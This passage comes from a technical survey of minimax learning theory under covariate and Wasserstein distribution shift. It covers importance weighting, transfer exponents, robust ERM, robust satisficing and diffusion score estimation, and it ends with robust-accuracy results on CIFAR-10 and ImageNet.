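In the first row the shift causes no loss, because the test inputs concentrate in a region that the training data cover as well as any other. The full factor-of-ten loss occurs only in the third row, which has the structure of the lower bound. A learner who knows only $B$ has to allow for the third case.

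### Why a norm constraint can fail

A natural alternative to the penalty is ERM over the norm ball, which minimises the training loss among all functions with $\|f\|\le1$. Without a shift, it also attains the minimax rate. Under covariate shift, Ma and colleagues construct a problem with $\beta=1$ in which its squared error is at least of order $B^3/n^2$. This exceeds the minimax rate $(B/n)^{2/3}$ when $B$ lies between about $n^{4/7}$ and $n^{2/3}$, or between 2,700 and 10,000 for a million examples. At the upper end, the error of constrained ERM does not shrink as $n$ grows, although the minimax error does. For moderate shifts, the lower bound is too small to be informative. At $B=10$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, it is of order $10^{-9}$.

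A simplified calculation shows one way the constraint can do harm. Let $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $B=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$. The true function has a single feature, whose coefficient uses the full norm of 1 that the constraint allows. This feature matters for the test inputs but is visible in only one in 10,000 training examples. All the training examples also show many rougher features, whose true coefficients are zero. Constrained ERM can lower its training loss by fitting noise with the rough features, but to stay inside the ball it must then shrink the coefficient of the rare one. This shrinkage raises the training loss only slightly, because so few examples show the rare feature. Constrained ERM therefore roughly halves that coefficient, which gives a squared error of about 0.26 on test inputs. Kernel ridge regression with $\lambda$ set for $B=10{,}000$ keeps 96% of the coefficient and has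 an error of about 0.012. Constrained ERM amounts to the same method with a $\lambda$ that the training data determine, and here that $\lambda$ is about 20 times too large.

*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the positive result to other losses, including those for quantile regression and classification. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that a family of unweighted methods, including kernel ridge regression, attains the minimax rate when the ratio is bounded. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) offers a way to adapt to an unknown $B$ when the learner has unlabelled test inputs. A preliminary model labels those inputs, and the learner uses the provisional labels to choose among candidate fits.

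### Importance weighting

The classical remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss of each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$. The weighted training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the test risk, because

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Big[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\Big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Whether importance weighting helps depends on whether the model can represent the true function. Suppose the engineer fits a straight line to training inputs that are uniform on $[0,1]$, while the test inputs are uniform on $[0.9,1]$. The density ratio is 10 on $[0.9,1]$ and 0 elsewhere, so importance weighting discards nine tenths of the data. With unit noise, the squared errors on test inputs are approximately:

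| True function | $n$ | Ordinary ERM | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| a straight line | 1,000 | 0.0034 | 0.020 |
| a straight line | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0020 |
| $x^2$ | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| $x^2$ | 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.0020 |

If the true function is a line, the discarded examples are informative, so weighting makes the error about six times as large. If the true function is $x^2$, ordinary ERM finds the best line for all of $[0,1]$, which misses the curve near 1 by an amount that more data cannot reduce. Weighting then gives a smaller error once there are about 1,100 examples.

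*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that, for parametric models in general, unweighted maximum likelihood is enough if the model contains the truth. Since a learner seldom knows whether it does, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, combine fits that use the weights to different degrees. Their combination does as well asymptotically as the best weighted average of the candidates when the model is wrong, and moves towards ordinary least squares when it is right.

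### Unbounded ratios

If $q/p$ has no upper limit, a small error on training inputs no longer guarantees a small error on test inputs, and the argument for unweighted kernel ridge regression breaks down. Ma and colleagues replace the bound by a finite second moment,

$$V^2=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Big[\Big(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big].$$

For example, let the test inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$ and the training density be $ax^{a-1}$, which vanishes at 0 when $a>1$. The ratio is then infinite at 0, but for $a<2$ its second moment is $1/(a(2-a))$, which is about 1.33 at $a=1.5$.

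With full importance weights, a single training example with a ratio of 10,000 would count as much as 10,000 ordinary ones, and its noise could dominate the fit. Ma and colleagues therefore cap the weights at a level that rises with $n$. By Markov's inequality, a cap of $t$ affects test inputs with a total probability of at most $V^2/t$, so a high cap introduces little bias. Kernel ridge regression with these truncated weights attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, with $V^2$ in place of $B$.

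The guarantee has two conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The first is a uniform bound on the kernel's eigenfunctions, which *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) criticises as difficult to verify. That paper proves convergence for truncated weights when the true function lies outside the RKHS. The second condition is that the learner knows the density ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) analyses a learner who must first estimate this ratio, and finds that fast convergence requires a substantially larger sample for the estimation than for the regression.

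The ordinary rate also does not require a finite second moment. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, derive the exact rate for the density $ax^{a-1}$. With training data alone and $\beta=1$, the ordinary rate $n^{-2/3}$ holds for all $a<2.5$, although $V^2$ is infinite for $a\ge 2$. For larger $a$, the rate slows to $n^{-3/(2+a)}$.

### The transfer exponent

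In some problems the density ratio does not even exist. If the training images show objects of every kind and the test images only one narrow kind, the test inputs may lie on a surface of lower dimension, to which the training distribution gives probability zero. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, handle such cases by comparing the probabilities of small balls. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the training and test distributions of the inputs. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma\ge0$ for which some constant $C>0$ satisfies

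$$P\big(\|X-x\|\le h\big)\ \ge\ C\,h^{\gamma}\,Q\big(\|X-x\|\le h\big)$$

for all test inputs $x$ and all radii $h$ up to the diameter of the input space. A bounded density ratio gives $\gamma=0$. A training density proportional to $|x|^{\gamma}$ with uniform test inputs has exponent $\gamma$. If the training inputs fill $d_P$ dimensions and the test inputs only $d_Q$, then $\gamma=d_P-d_Q$. The exponent is not symmetric: in the last case, exchanging training and test data makes it infinite, since most test inputs then have no training examples near them.

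Kpotufe and Martinet study classification with a $\beta$-smooth label probability, $\beta\le1$, and margin exponent $\alpha$. The learner has $n$ training examples and $m$ labelled examples from the test distribution, which has dimension $d$ and spreads its mass fairly evenly. The minimax excess risk has the rate

$$\Big(n^{\frac{2\beta+d}{2\beta+d+\gamma}}+m\Big)^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}.$$

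With $m=0$ this is $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d+\gamma)}$, so the exponent $\gamma$ acts like $\gamma$ additional input dimensions. Labelled test examples start to matter once $m$ exceeds the first term in the bracket. The table uses $\beta=\alpha=1$ and a million training examples, and omits constants.

| Situation | $d$ | $\gamma$ | Excess risk from training data alone | Labelled test examples that do as well |
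|---|---|---|---|---|
| bounded ratio, one input | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| training density proportional to $\lvert x\rvert$, uniform test inputs | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 |
| training inputs in ten dimensions, test inputs on a plane | 2 | 8 | 0.1 | 100 |

In the last row, a hundred labelled test examples are as useful as a million training examples, because nearly all the training examples lie far from the plane. A nearest-neighbour vote on the pooled data attains the rate. The lower bound holds even for a learner who knows both input distributions, so unlabelled data cannot improve the rate.

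Kpotufe and Martinet also give a procedure that chooses which test inputs to label without knowing $\gamma$. It selects a test input only if too few of its neighbours already have labels, and it will probably select none when $n^{d/(d+\gamma)}$ exceeds a constant times the number of available test inputs. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) treats regression with test inputs on or near a lower-dimensional surface. In this setting, applying earlier transfer exponents directly can miss the minimax rate, while a local polynomial estimator attains it and can exploit smoothness above 1.

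### When two samples do better than either alone

The larger term in the bracket of Kpotufe and Martinet's formula sets the rate, so a learner with both kinds of data achieves no better rate than one who uses only the more useful sample. This holds for the worst pair of distributions with a given $\gamma$, but Zhou and Yang show that it can fail for a particular pair.

Take their training density $ax^{a-1}$ with $a=4$, uniform test inputs, $\beta=1$ and a million training examples. The transfer exponent is 3, for which the general formula with $\alpha=1$ gives an error of order 0.01. The exact minimax squared error from the training data is of order 0.001. With $m$ labelled test examples as well, and $m$ between $\sqrt n$ and $n$, it becomes

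$$\Big(\frac mn\Big)^{1/3}m^{-2/3}.$$

At $m=32{,}000$ the test examples alone also give an error of about 0.001, but both samples together give 0.0003. Reaching 0.0003 with one sample alone would take ten million training examples or about 180,000 labelled test examples. Below $x=0.2$ the test examples are denser, and the error is about what they would give alone. Above that point the training examples are denser and reduce the error further.

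Zamolodtchikov finds the same effect for unbounded inputs, where the transfer exponent is infinite. The rate instead depends on the supremum of the $s$ for which $\mathbb E_{x\sim q}[p(x)^{-s}]$ is finite, an index of how often test inputs fall where training inputs are rare. If both distributions are exponential and the test inputs are twice as large on average, this index is $1/2$. For a Lipschitz function of one variable, the error from training data alone then falls like $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $n^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms. With $m$ between $\sqrt n$ and $n$ labelled test examples, the rate improves to $(nm)^{-1/3}$. More smoothness does not always compensate for poor coverage. For estimating an average over the test distribution, *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves a lower bound that stays the same however many bounded derivatives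 the regression function has.

Xiang, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link*, restate the result that pooling the samples improves the error by at most a constant factor when the density ratio is bounded. They find an exception outside covariate shift proper, where the test function is the running integral of the training function, as when one sensor records speed and another records distance. For $\beta=1$, 10,000 speed readings alone or 100,000 distance readings alone give a squared error of order 0.0001 for the distance curve, and together they give 0.00003. When both kinds of reading are used to estimate speed instead, pooling again does not improve the rate if the ratio is bounded.

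## Test distributions within a transport distance of the training distribution

Unlike a bound on the density ratio, a Wasserstein budget allows test inputs that never occur in training, such as the readings of a sensor that has drifted out of its old range. A budget of $w$ in the distance of order $p$, written $W_p$, again requires $(\mathbb E\|Z-Z'\|^p)^{1/p}\le w$, where $Z'$ is the shifted version of an example $Z$. The worst-case risk is then

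$$R_{w,p}(f)=\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le w}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

and robust ERM minimises the same expression with the empirical distribution $P_n$ in place of $P$.

### Largest moves and average moves

In the limit $p=\infty$, the budget $w$ limits the largest distance any example moves instead of an average distance. If only inputs may move, $R_{w,\infty}(f)$ equals the risk under an attack of radius $r=w$. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) proves this for continuous losses and predictors. The two risks are equal because moving every example to the worst point within distance $w$ gives a distribution inside the ball, and no distribution in the ball moves any example further. On the training set, robust ERM over this ball is therefore the problem that adversarial training tries to solve.

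For finite $p$, the adversary can move some examples further by moving others less. The two training examples with reading 1 and true values 1 and 3 again illustrate this, with the lines $f(x)=ax$, squared loss and $w=0.5$.

| What the budget limits | Slope from robust ERM | Worst-case training loss |
|---|---|---|
| largest move ($p=\infty$) | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| root-mean-square move ($p=2$) | 1.42 | 3.48 |
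| average move ($p=1$) | 0 | 5 |

At $p=2$ the worst-case loss is $(\sqrt{\text{training loss}}+w|a|)^2$, a known formula that Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) restate in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*. The adversary moves each reading in proportion to its residual. At slope 1.42, it moves the first reading by 0.18 and the second by 0.68.

At $p=1$ the adversary can move a fraction $0.5/D$ of the mass over any distance $D$. With $a=1$ and $D=500$, moving this thousandth of the mass adds about 250 to the average loss. The increase grows without limit as $D$ grows, so the worst-case loss is infinite for every line except the flat one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* points out that the same happens for every loss that grows faster than linearly. Theorems for $p=1$ therefore usually assume bounded data or a Lipschitz loss.

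The order $p$ matters just as much in classification. If every reading is at distance 1 from the threshold, an adversary with $w=0.1$ can cause errors on 10% of the readings at $p=1$, 1% at $p=2$ and none at $p=\infty$.

### Worst-case risk as an average of a modified loss

The supremum over distributions looks intractable, but it has a simpler dual form. Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, build their analysis on the identity

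$$R_{w,p}(f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda w^p+\mathbb E_P[\varphi_\lambda(Z)]\Big\},\qquad \varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell_f(z')-\lambda\|z-z'\|^p\big\},$$

where $\ell_f(z)$ is the loss of $f$ on the example $z$. One can read $\lambda$ as a price for transport. The modified loss $\varphi_\lambda(z)$ is the highest loss the adversary can reach from $z$ after paying for the move. For any paired examples, $\ell_f(Z')\le\varphi_\lambda(Z)+\lambda\|Z-Z'\|^p$, and averaging shows that the right side of the identity is at least the left. The duality theorem adds that the best price gives equality. In the threshold example with $p=1$, the modified loss is $\max(0,1-\lambda)$, and minimising $0.1\lambda+\max(0,1-\lambda)$ gives $\lambda=1$ and a worst-case error of 10%, as before.

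The right side contains only an ordinary expectation over $P$, which the learner can estimate by an average over the training examples. The usual theory of ERM then applies, except that the average has to be accurate for all relevant prices as well as all predictors. Suppose the loss is $L$-Lipschitz. At $p=1$, no move is profitable at a price of $L$, so the relevant prices lie between 0 and $L$. For larger $p$, short moves are very cheap, and the price can be as high as $L/w^{p-1}$. Lee and Raginsky conclude that the excess of robust ERM over the robust benchmark is at most of order

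$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big(C+M+\frac{L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{w^{p-1}}\Big),$$

where $C$ measures the richness of the class, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\mathrm{diam}$ is the diameter of the space of examples. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary rate $1/\sqrt n$, whatever $w$ is.

### Small budgets

At $p=2$ the bound grows like $1/(w\sqrt n)$ as $w$ shrinks, even though the problem reduces to ordinary learning at $w=0$. With $L=\mathrm{diam}=1$ and 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.1 at $w=0.1$ and 1 at $w=0.01$, ignoring constants.

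Lee and Raginsky's second bound is useful when the allowed transport distance $w$ is small. If the loss of the ordinary ERM solution is $L$-Lipschitz, its worst-case excess risk is at most its ordinary excess risk plus $Lw$. If a learner uses ordinary ERM for small $w$ and robust ERM for large $w$, the shift adds at most the smaller of $w$ and $1/(w\sqrt n)$ to the excess risk, up to constants. The smaller of these two terms never exceeds $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 with 10,000 examples.

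Later analyses removed more of the problem. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, treat $p=1$, where the earlier bound stays finite but keeps a superfluous term at $w=0$. They show that the range of relevant prices narrows to a point as $w$ tends to zero, so their bound on the gap between training and population risk recovers the ordinary one. It also applies to attacks of radius $w$, because the ball of order 1 contains every distribution that such an attack can produce. For $p=2$, Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses the expansion

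$$R_{w,2}(f)=R(f)+w\sqrt{\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell_f(Z)\|^2}+O(w^2),$$

which holds if the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz. With a small budget, robust ERM is then close to ERM with a penalty on steep losses, and the penalty disappears with $w$.

If the loss can jump, a small budget can make learning harder. Lee and Raginsky give an example with training data uniform on $[0,1]$ and test data that may reach up to 2. One predictor has a loss of 1 everywhere, and another has a loss of 0 below 1 and, say, 10 from 1 upwards. Ordinary ERM always picks the second, because no training point lies above the jump. At $p=1$ and $w=0.01$, an adversary who knows the distribution can push the top 14% of the mass over the jump, which gives the second predictor a worst-case risk of 1.41. Robust ERM with ten examples picks the first predictor only if the largest example is within 0.1 of the jump, which happens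 with probability 65%. At $w=0.02$ the probability rises to 89%, because the adversary can use points further from the jump.

These are upper bounds. The rate $1/\sqrt n$ at $p=1$ cannot be improved for bounded losses in general, because it cannot be improved even at $w=0$. For larger $p$, no matching lower bound shows that the factor $1/w^{p-1}$ is necessary.

### Error on one shifted target

The worst case over a ball may be far from what a predictor meets in use. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead consider a single target distribution $Q$ at distance $\Delta=W_1(P,Q)$ from the training distribution. They measure the excess over $R_Q^*$, the lowest risk in the class under $Q$. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss, the excess of ordinary ERM is at most

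$$L\Delta+\big[R_P^*-R_Q^*\big]+O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

The proof combines two bounds. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ raises any predictor's risk by at most $L\Delta$, and the risk of ERM under $P$ exceeds $R_P^*$ by order $1/\sqrt n$. The bracketed term is the difference between the best attainable risks under $P$ and $Q$, which can be negative and is at most $L\Delta$.

An example shows that the linear term cannot be smaller. An engineer chooses a gain $a$ between 0 and 1 so that the scaled reading $az$ is close to 1, with loss $|1-az|$. In training, $z$ is always 1, so ERM chooses $a=1$ and has zero loss. If $z$ is always $1+\Delta$ in use, ERM has a loss of $\Delta$, while the gain $1/(1+\Delta)$ would give zero loss. Li and colleagues prove that the bound holds with equality here for every target distribution, apart from the sampling term, which is zero.

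Their example concerns ERM, but a short calculation extends it to all learners. Suppose the reading in use is either $1+w$ or $1-w$. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner must choose a single gain. The gain $a=1-w/2$ minimises the worst-case excess, which is $\frac w2(1-w)$ in either case. At $w=0.1$ this is 0.045, compared with 0.1 for ERM. The order $w+1/\sqrt n$ is therefore minimax for Lipschitz losses in general, and ordinary ERM attains it. Robust methods can improve the constant or do better on particular problems.

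For robust ERM over a ball of order 1 and radius $w$, Li and colleagues replace $L\Delta$ by

$$L\max(0,\Delta-w)+\Lambda_w,$$

where $\Lambda_w$ is the amount by which an adversary with budget $w$ can raise the risk of the best training-environment predictor. A larger radius leaves less of the shift uncovered but increases the penalty $\Lambda_w$, which is at most $Lw$. At $w=\Delta$ the sum is thus never larger than the corresponding term for ERM. It is smaller if the best predictor is less sensitive than $L$ allows. For instance, if losses in the class can have slopes up to 10 but the best predictor's loss has slope 2, the terms are $10\Delta$ for ERM and $2\Delta$ for robust ERM.

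But both numbers are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be closer together. With enough data, ordinary ERM often finds nearly the same predictor, whose risk then also rises by at most $2\Delta$. In the gain example, robust ERM makes the same choice as ERM for every radius below 1, because the worst-case loss $1-a+wa$ is smallest at $a=1$.

### Robust satisficing

A different way to limit sensitivity is robust satisficing. The user sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the training loss instead of a radius. Among all predictors, the method then looks for the smallest slope $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

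$$R_Q(f)\le \text{lowest training loss}+\varepsilon+k\,W_1(Q,P_n).$$

Li and colleagues show that the target error of robust satisficing has the term $k\Delta+\varepsilon$ in place of $L\Delta$, with $k\le L$. Robust satisficing therefore reduces the coefficient on the distance, whereas robust ERM subtracts from the distance itself. In the gain example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, robust satisficing chooses $a=0.8$, which gives the following losses.

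| Reading in use | Lowest possible loss | ERM, and robust ERM with $w<1$ | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The lower gain helps when readings rise and hurts when they fall or stay the same.

Which method has the smaller bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. If the user knows its size but not its direction, robust ERM can use that size as its radius, so that no part of the shift is uncovered. If robust satisficing uses the worst loss ERM could have at that distance as its reference level, the two methods' penalties agree up to sampling error. The bound for robust satisficing is still larger because it includes the term $k\Delta$.

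Now suppose the user knows the direction, for example that demand for a product will rise, but has to guess the size. The radius becomes the distance to the guessed target, and the reference level becomes ERM's loss under that target. Robust satisficing then has the smaller penalty, because it prepares for one distribution and robust ERM for the worst in a ball. It also has the smaller shift term if

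$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\le1-\frac kL.$$

At $k=L/2$, this means the true shift is at least twice the guess. If the guess is correct or too high, robust ERM has the smaller shift term but the larger penalty, and the theory does not show which method is better.

Li and colleagues tested this in a stock-planning problem, in which a planner orders goods in advance and covers shortages with transfers and emergency orders. Robust satisficing had the lower total cost when advance orders were cheap and the planner greatly underestimated the rise in demand. Its advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive. When they were more expensive and the planner overestimated the rise, robust satisficing had the higher total cost.

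### Choosing the radius

Even without a shift, the empirical distribution $P_n$ differs from the true distribution $P$, and early theory chose the radius to cover this difference. If the ball around $P_n$ contains $P$, every predictor's worst-case training loss is at least its true risk. *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) shows in its setting that, by the same argument, the excess risk of robust ERM is at most $2Lw$.

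In high dimensions, the required radius shrinks slowly as examples are added. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ examples leave gaps of width about $n^{-1/d}$, and most of the mass of $P$ must move about that far to reach an example. For the ball to contain $P$ when $d>2$, its radius must therefore be of order $n^{-1/d}$. With a million examples in the ten-dimensional unit cube, this is about 0.25 before constants, and reducing it to 0.025 would take $10^{16}$ examples. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) contrasts this with balls in the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that compares the averages of smooth functions, where the radius needs to be only of order $1/\sqrt n$.

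The learner needs accurate average losses only for the predictors in its class, so the transport ball need not cover $P$. Gao shows that, for $p$ between 1 and 2, a radius $w$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, is enough for the true risk of every predictor to be at most its worst-case training loss plus a remainder of order $1/n$. This radius is enough because robust ERM adds about $w$ times the steepness of the loss to the training loss, while random sampling changes the training loss by about the steepness divided by $\sqrt n$. For example, if the data are normal with unit variance in every direction, an $L$-Lipschitz loss has a standard deviation of at most $L$ in any dimension. With 10,000 examples, a radius of 0.02 adds $0.02L$ in the typical $p=1$ case, which covers two standard deviations of the average loss of a single predictor. Covering a whole class requires a larger constant.

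Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, remove the remainder, including for losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks. Their budget limits the average transport cost. At $p=2$ the cost is the squared distance, so a budget of order $1/\sqrt n$ corresponds to a distance of order $n^{-1/4}$, which is larger than Gao's.

The theorem sets no upper limit on the budget, but its guarantee is trivial when the budget is well above a certain threshold. The adversary can then move all the probability mass to the points where some predictor has its highest loss, and the guarantee only bounds that predictor's risk by its maximum loss. The theorem also requires a large sample, especially when the threshold is low. Even with losses of at most 1, a class complexity of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, it requires more than 147,000 examples.

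A radius that shrinks with $n$ protects only against overfitting. Li and colleagues point out that it does not protect against a shift whose size stays fixed as $n$ grows. Their bounds, like those of Lee and Raginsky, have a separate term of order $1/\sqrt n$ for the sampling error, so the radius only has to account for the expected shift.

### Regression with neural networks

For $\beta$-smooth regression functions with $\beta\ge1$, the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues analyses robust ERM over ReLU networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most $K$. The loss is Lipschitz, and the learner chooses $K$. The excess over the robust benchmark is at most of order

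$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{2d+3\beta}}+w\,n^{\frac{d+1}{2d+3\beta}}$$

up to logarithms. The second term grows with the sample size, because this version of the theorem lets $K$ grow with $n$ so that the networks can approximate the true function more closely. An adversary with an average budget can move mass to wherever the fitted function is steepest, which costs up to order $wK$.

A learner that knows $w$ can avoid this growth. For general $K$, the bound contains an approximation error $K^{-\beta/(d+1)}$ and the shift term $wK$. If the learner stops raising $K$ once the two are equal, the shift contributes only $w^{\beta/(\beta+d+1)}$. For example, with $d=1$, $\beta=2$, $w=0.001$ and $10^8$ examples, the shift term is 0.03 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants.

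The problem does not arise when the largest move is capped. Liu and colleagues (2023) obtain the same first term for adversarial training, but their term for an attack of radius $r$ is $r\,n^{-(d+3\beta-1)/(2d+3\beta)}$, which shrinks as the sample grows because the adversary can exploit only the slope near each input.

None of these network bounds has a matching lower bound, and they are probably far from optimal. For squared loss, the 2025 paper improves the statistical term to $n^{-2\beta/(2d+5\beta)}$. With $d=1$, $\beta=2$ and a million examples, this term is 0.01, while the minimax rate without a shift, $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, is 0.000016.

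### Score estimation for diffusion models

Matching bounds exist for estimating the score in diffusion models, which generate images or other data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density, and a diffusion model needs it at every noise level. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, study how well a learner can estimate the score when the data distribution shifts by at most $w$ in the Wasserstein distance of order 2.

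The learner has $n$ clean examples from the original distribution, and the loss is the squared error of the estimated score under the shifted one, averaged over noise times from $t_0$ to $T$. At small times $t$, the noise has variance of about $t$. For data in a bounded region of fixed dimension $d$, the minimax risk has the rate

$$\frac1{T-t_0}\Big(\frac1{n\,t_0^{d/2}}+\frac{w^2}{t_0}\Big).$$

Both bounds hold for small $t_0$, with $T\ge2t_0$, $w\le\sqrt{t_0}$ and roughly $n\ge t_0^{-d/2}$.

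If all the data lie at a single point, the noisy data at time $t$ are approximately normal with variance $t$, and shifting the point by $w$ changes the score by $w/t$. Squaring this change and integrating over time from $t_0$ gives the perturbation term, about $w^2/t_0$. When $w\le\sqrt{t_0}$, the noise hides the direction of the shift, so no fixed score function can be accurate for both directions. The term is quadratic in $w$ because the loss is a squared error, whereas the Lipschitz losses above gave a linear term.

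With $d=4$, $t_0=0.001$ and $10^8$ examples, the critical budget is about 0.003, ignoring constants. A later starting time $t_0$ reduces both terms but leaves more noise in the generated data.

The estimator that attains the rate mixes the empirical distribution with a small share of a broad Gaussian, adds the same noise as the diffusion process, and computes the score of the result. The Gaussian keeps the estimated density from becoming too small where examples are scarce. The estimator does not use robust ERM or depend on $w$, and it is optimal for all $w$ up to $\sqrt{t_0}$, as in Chao and Dobriban's least-squares results for corrupted training responses.

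If the original data lie in an unknown subspace of known dimension $k\ge2$, a variant of the estimator has $t_0^{k/2}$ in place of $t_0^{d/2}$ in its statistical term. The perturbation term stays the same, because the shifted data may leave the subspace. Luo and colleagues also construct neural networks that approximate the estimator closely enough to keep the rate, but they do not prove that training finds such networks.

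## What experiments with trained neural networks show

A minimax rate concerns the best learner on the worst distribution in a class, whereas an experiment measures the error of one trained network on one test set, usually under a fixed set of attacks. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on how training data affect robustness to attacks on test inputs. Most of the mathematical results assume simple synthetic distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians, while the experiments typically use only images. For photographs, nobody knows the smoothness $\beta$, the margin exponent $\alpha$ or even how many dimensions matter. Measurements therefore cannot confirm a rate directly, but they show how large the robust error still is and how fast it falls.

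### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack programs. On CIFAR-10 the attack may change each colour value by up to $r=8/255$, about 3% of its range. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual radius is $r=4/255$.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) presents the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the highest figure for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks.

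| | CIFAR-10, $r=8/255$ | ImageNet, $r=4/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| robust accuracy | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| ordinary accuracy of the same network | 93.6% | 83.9% |
| best ordinary accuracy of any network in Bunzel's comparison | 99.5% | 91.0% |

The attack lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 18 points and the ImageNet network's by 13. Without an attack, they are 6 and 7 points less accurate than the best ordinary networks, partly because of differences in architecture and training data. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, but these averages include many older and weaker robust networks.

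*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius for a randomised network without adversarial training. Randomised networks require a different attack, which here averages over 20 random draws, so this figure is not strictly comparable with those in the table.

All these figures are upper limits on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that existing ones miss. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that most evaluations had overstated robustness by over 10 points.

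Amini and colleagues set the current CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy by modifying an adversarially trained network that had scored 73.7%. They replaced each internal signal with its average wherever the two were close. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the gradient zero there, which hinders attacks that follow gradients. Although one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, part of the 1.6-point gain may come from making successful perturbations harder to find rather than from making fewer images vulnerable.

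Certified accuracy gives a lower limit instead. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose outputs provably cannot change by more than the input does. One such network has a certified accuracy of 61.7% on CIFAR-10 for a Euclidean radius of $36/255\approx0.14$. The leaderboard's attack can move an image up to $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$ in Euclidean distance, about 12 times that radius.

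### How fast robust error falls with more data

For a smooth label probability, the minimax rate includes the statistical term $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}$. If $d$ is the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and $\alpha=\beta=1$, the exponent is 0.00065 in magnitude. Ignoring constants, the term would be 0.99 with 50,000 examples, and doubling the data would lower it by less than 0.05%.

Real networks improve much faster with more data. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. More computation without more data helped much less. Schmidt and colleagues had already shown experimentally in 2018 that networks require more images for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy.

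This does not contradict the minimax theorem, since photographs are a much easier case than the worst distribution in the class, presumably because they vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. But we cannot infer that number from the measured curve. Suppose doubling the data lowers the error from 50% to 45%, which is an exponent of 0.15. With $\alpha=1$, the formula gives this exponent for $\beta=1$ and $d\approx11$, but also for $\beta=2$ and $d\approx22$. If 10 points of the error are unavoidable, the rest falls from 40 to 35 points, and $\beta=1$ then requires $d\approx8$. Moreover, the full curves that Prach and Lampert measured on three data sets are S-shaped in the logarithm of $n$, so no single exponent describes them.

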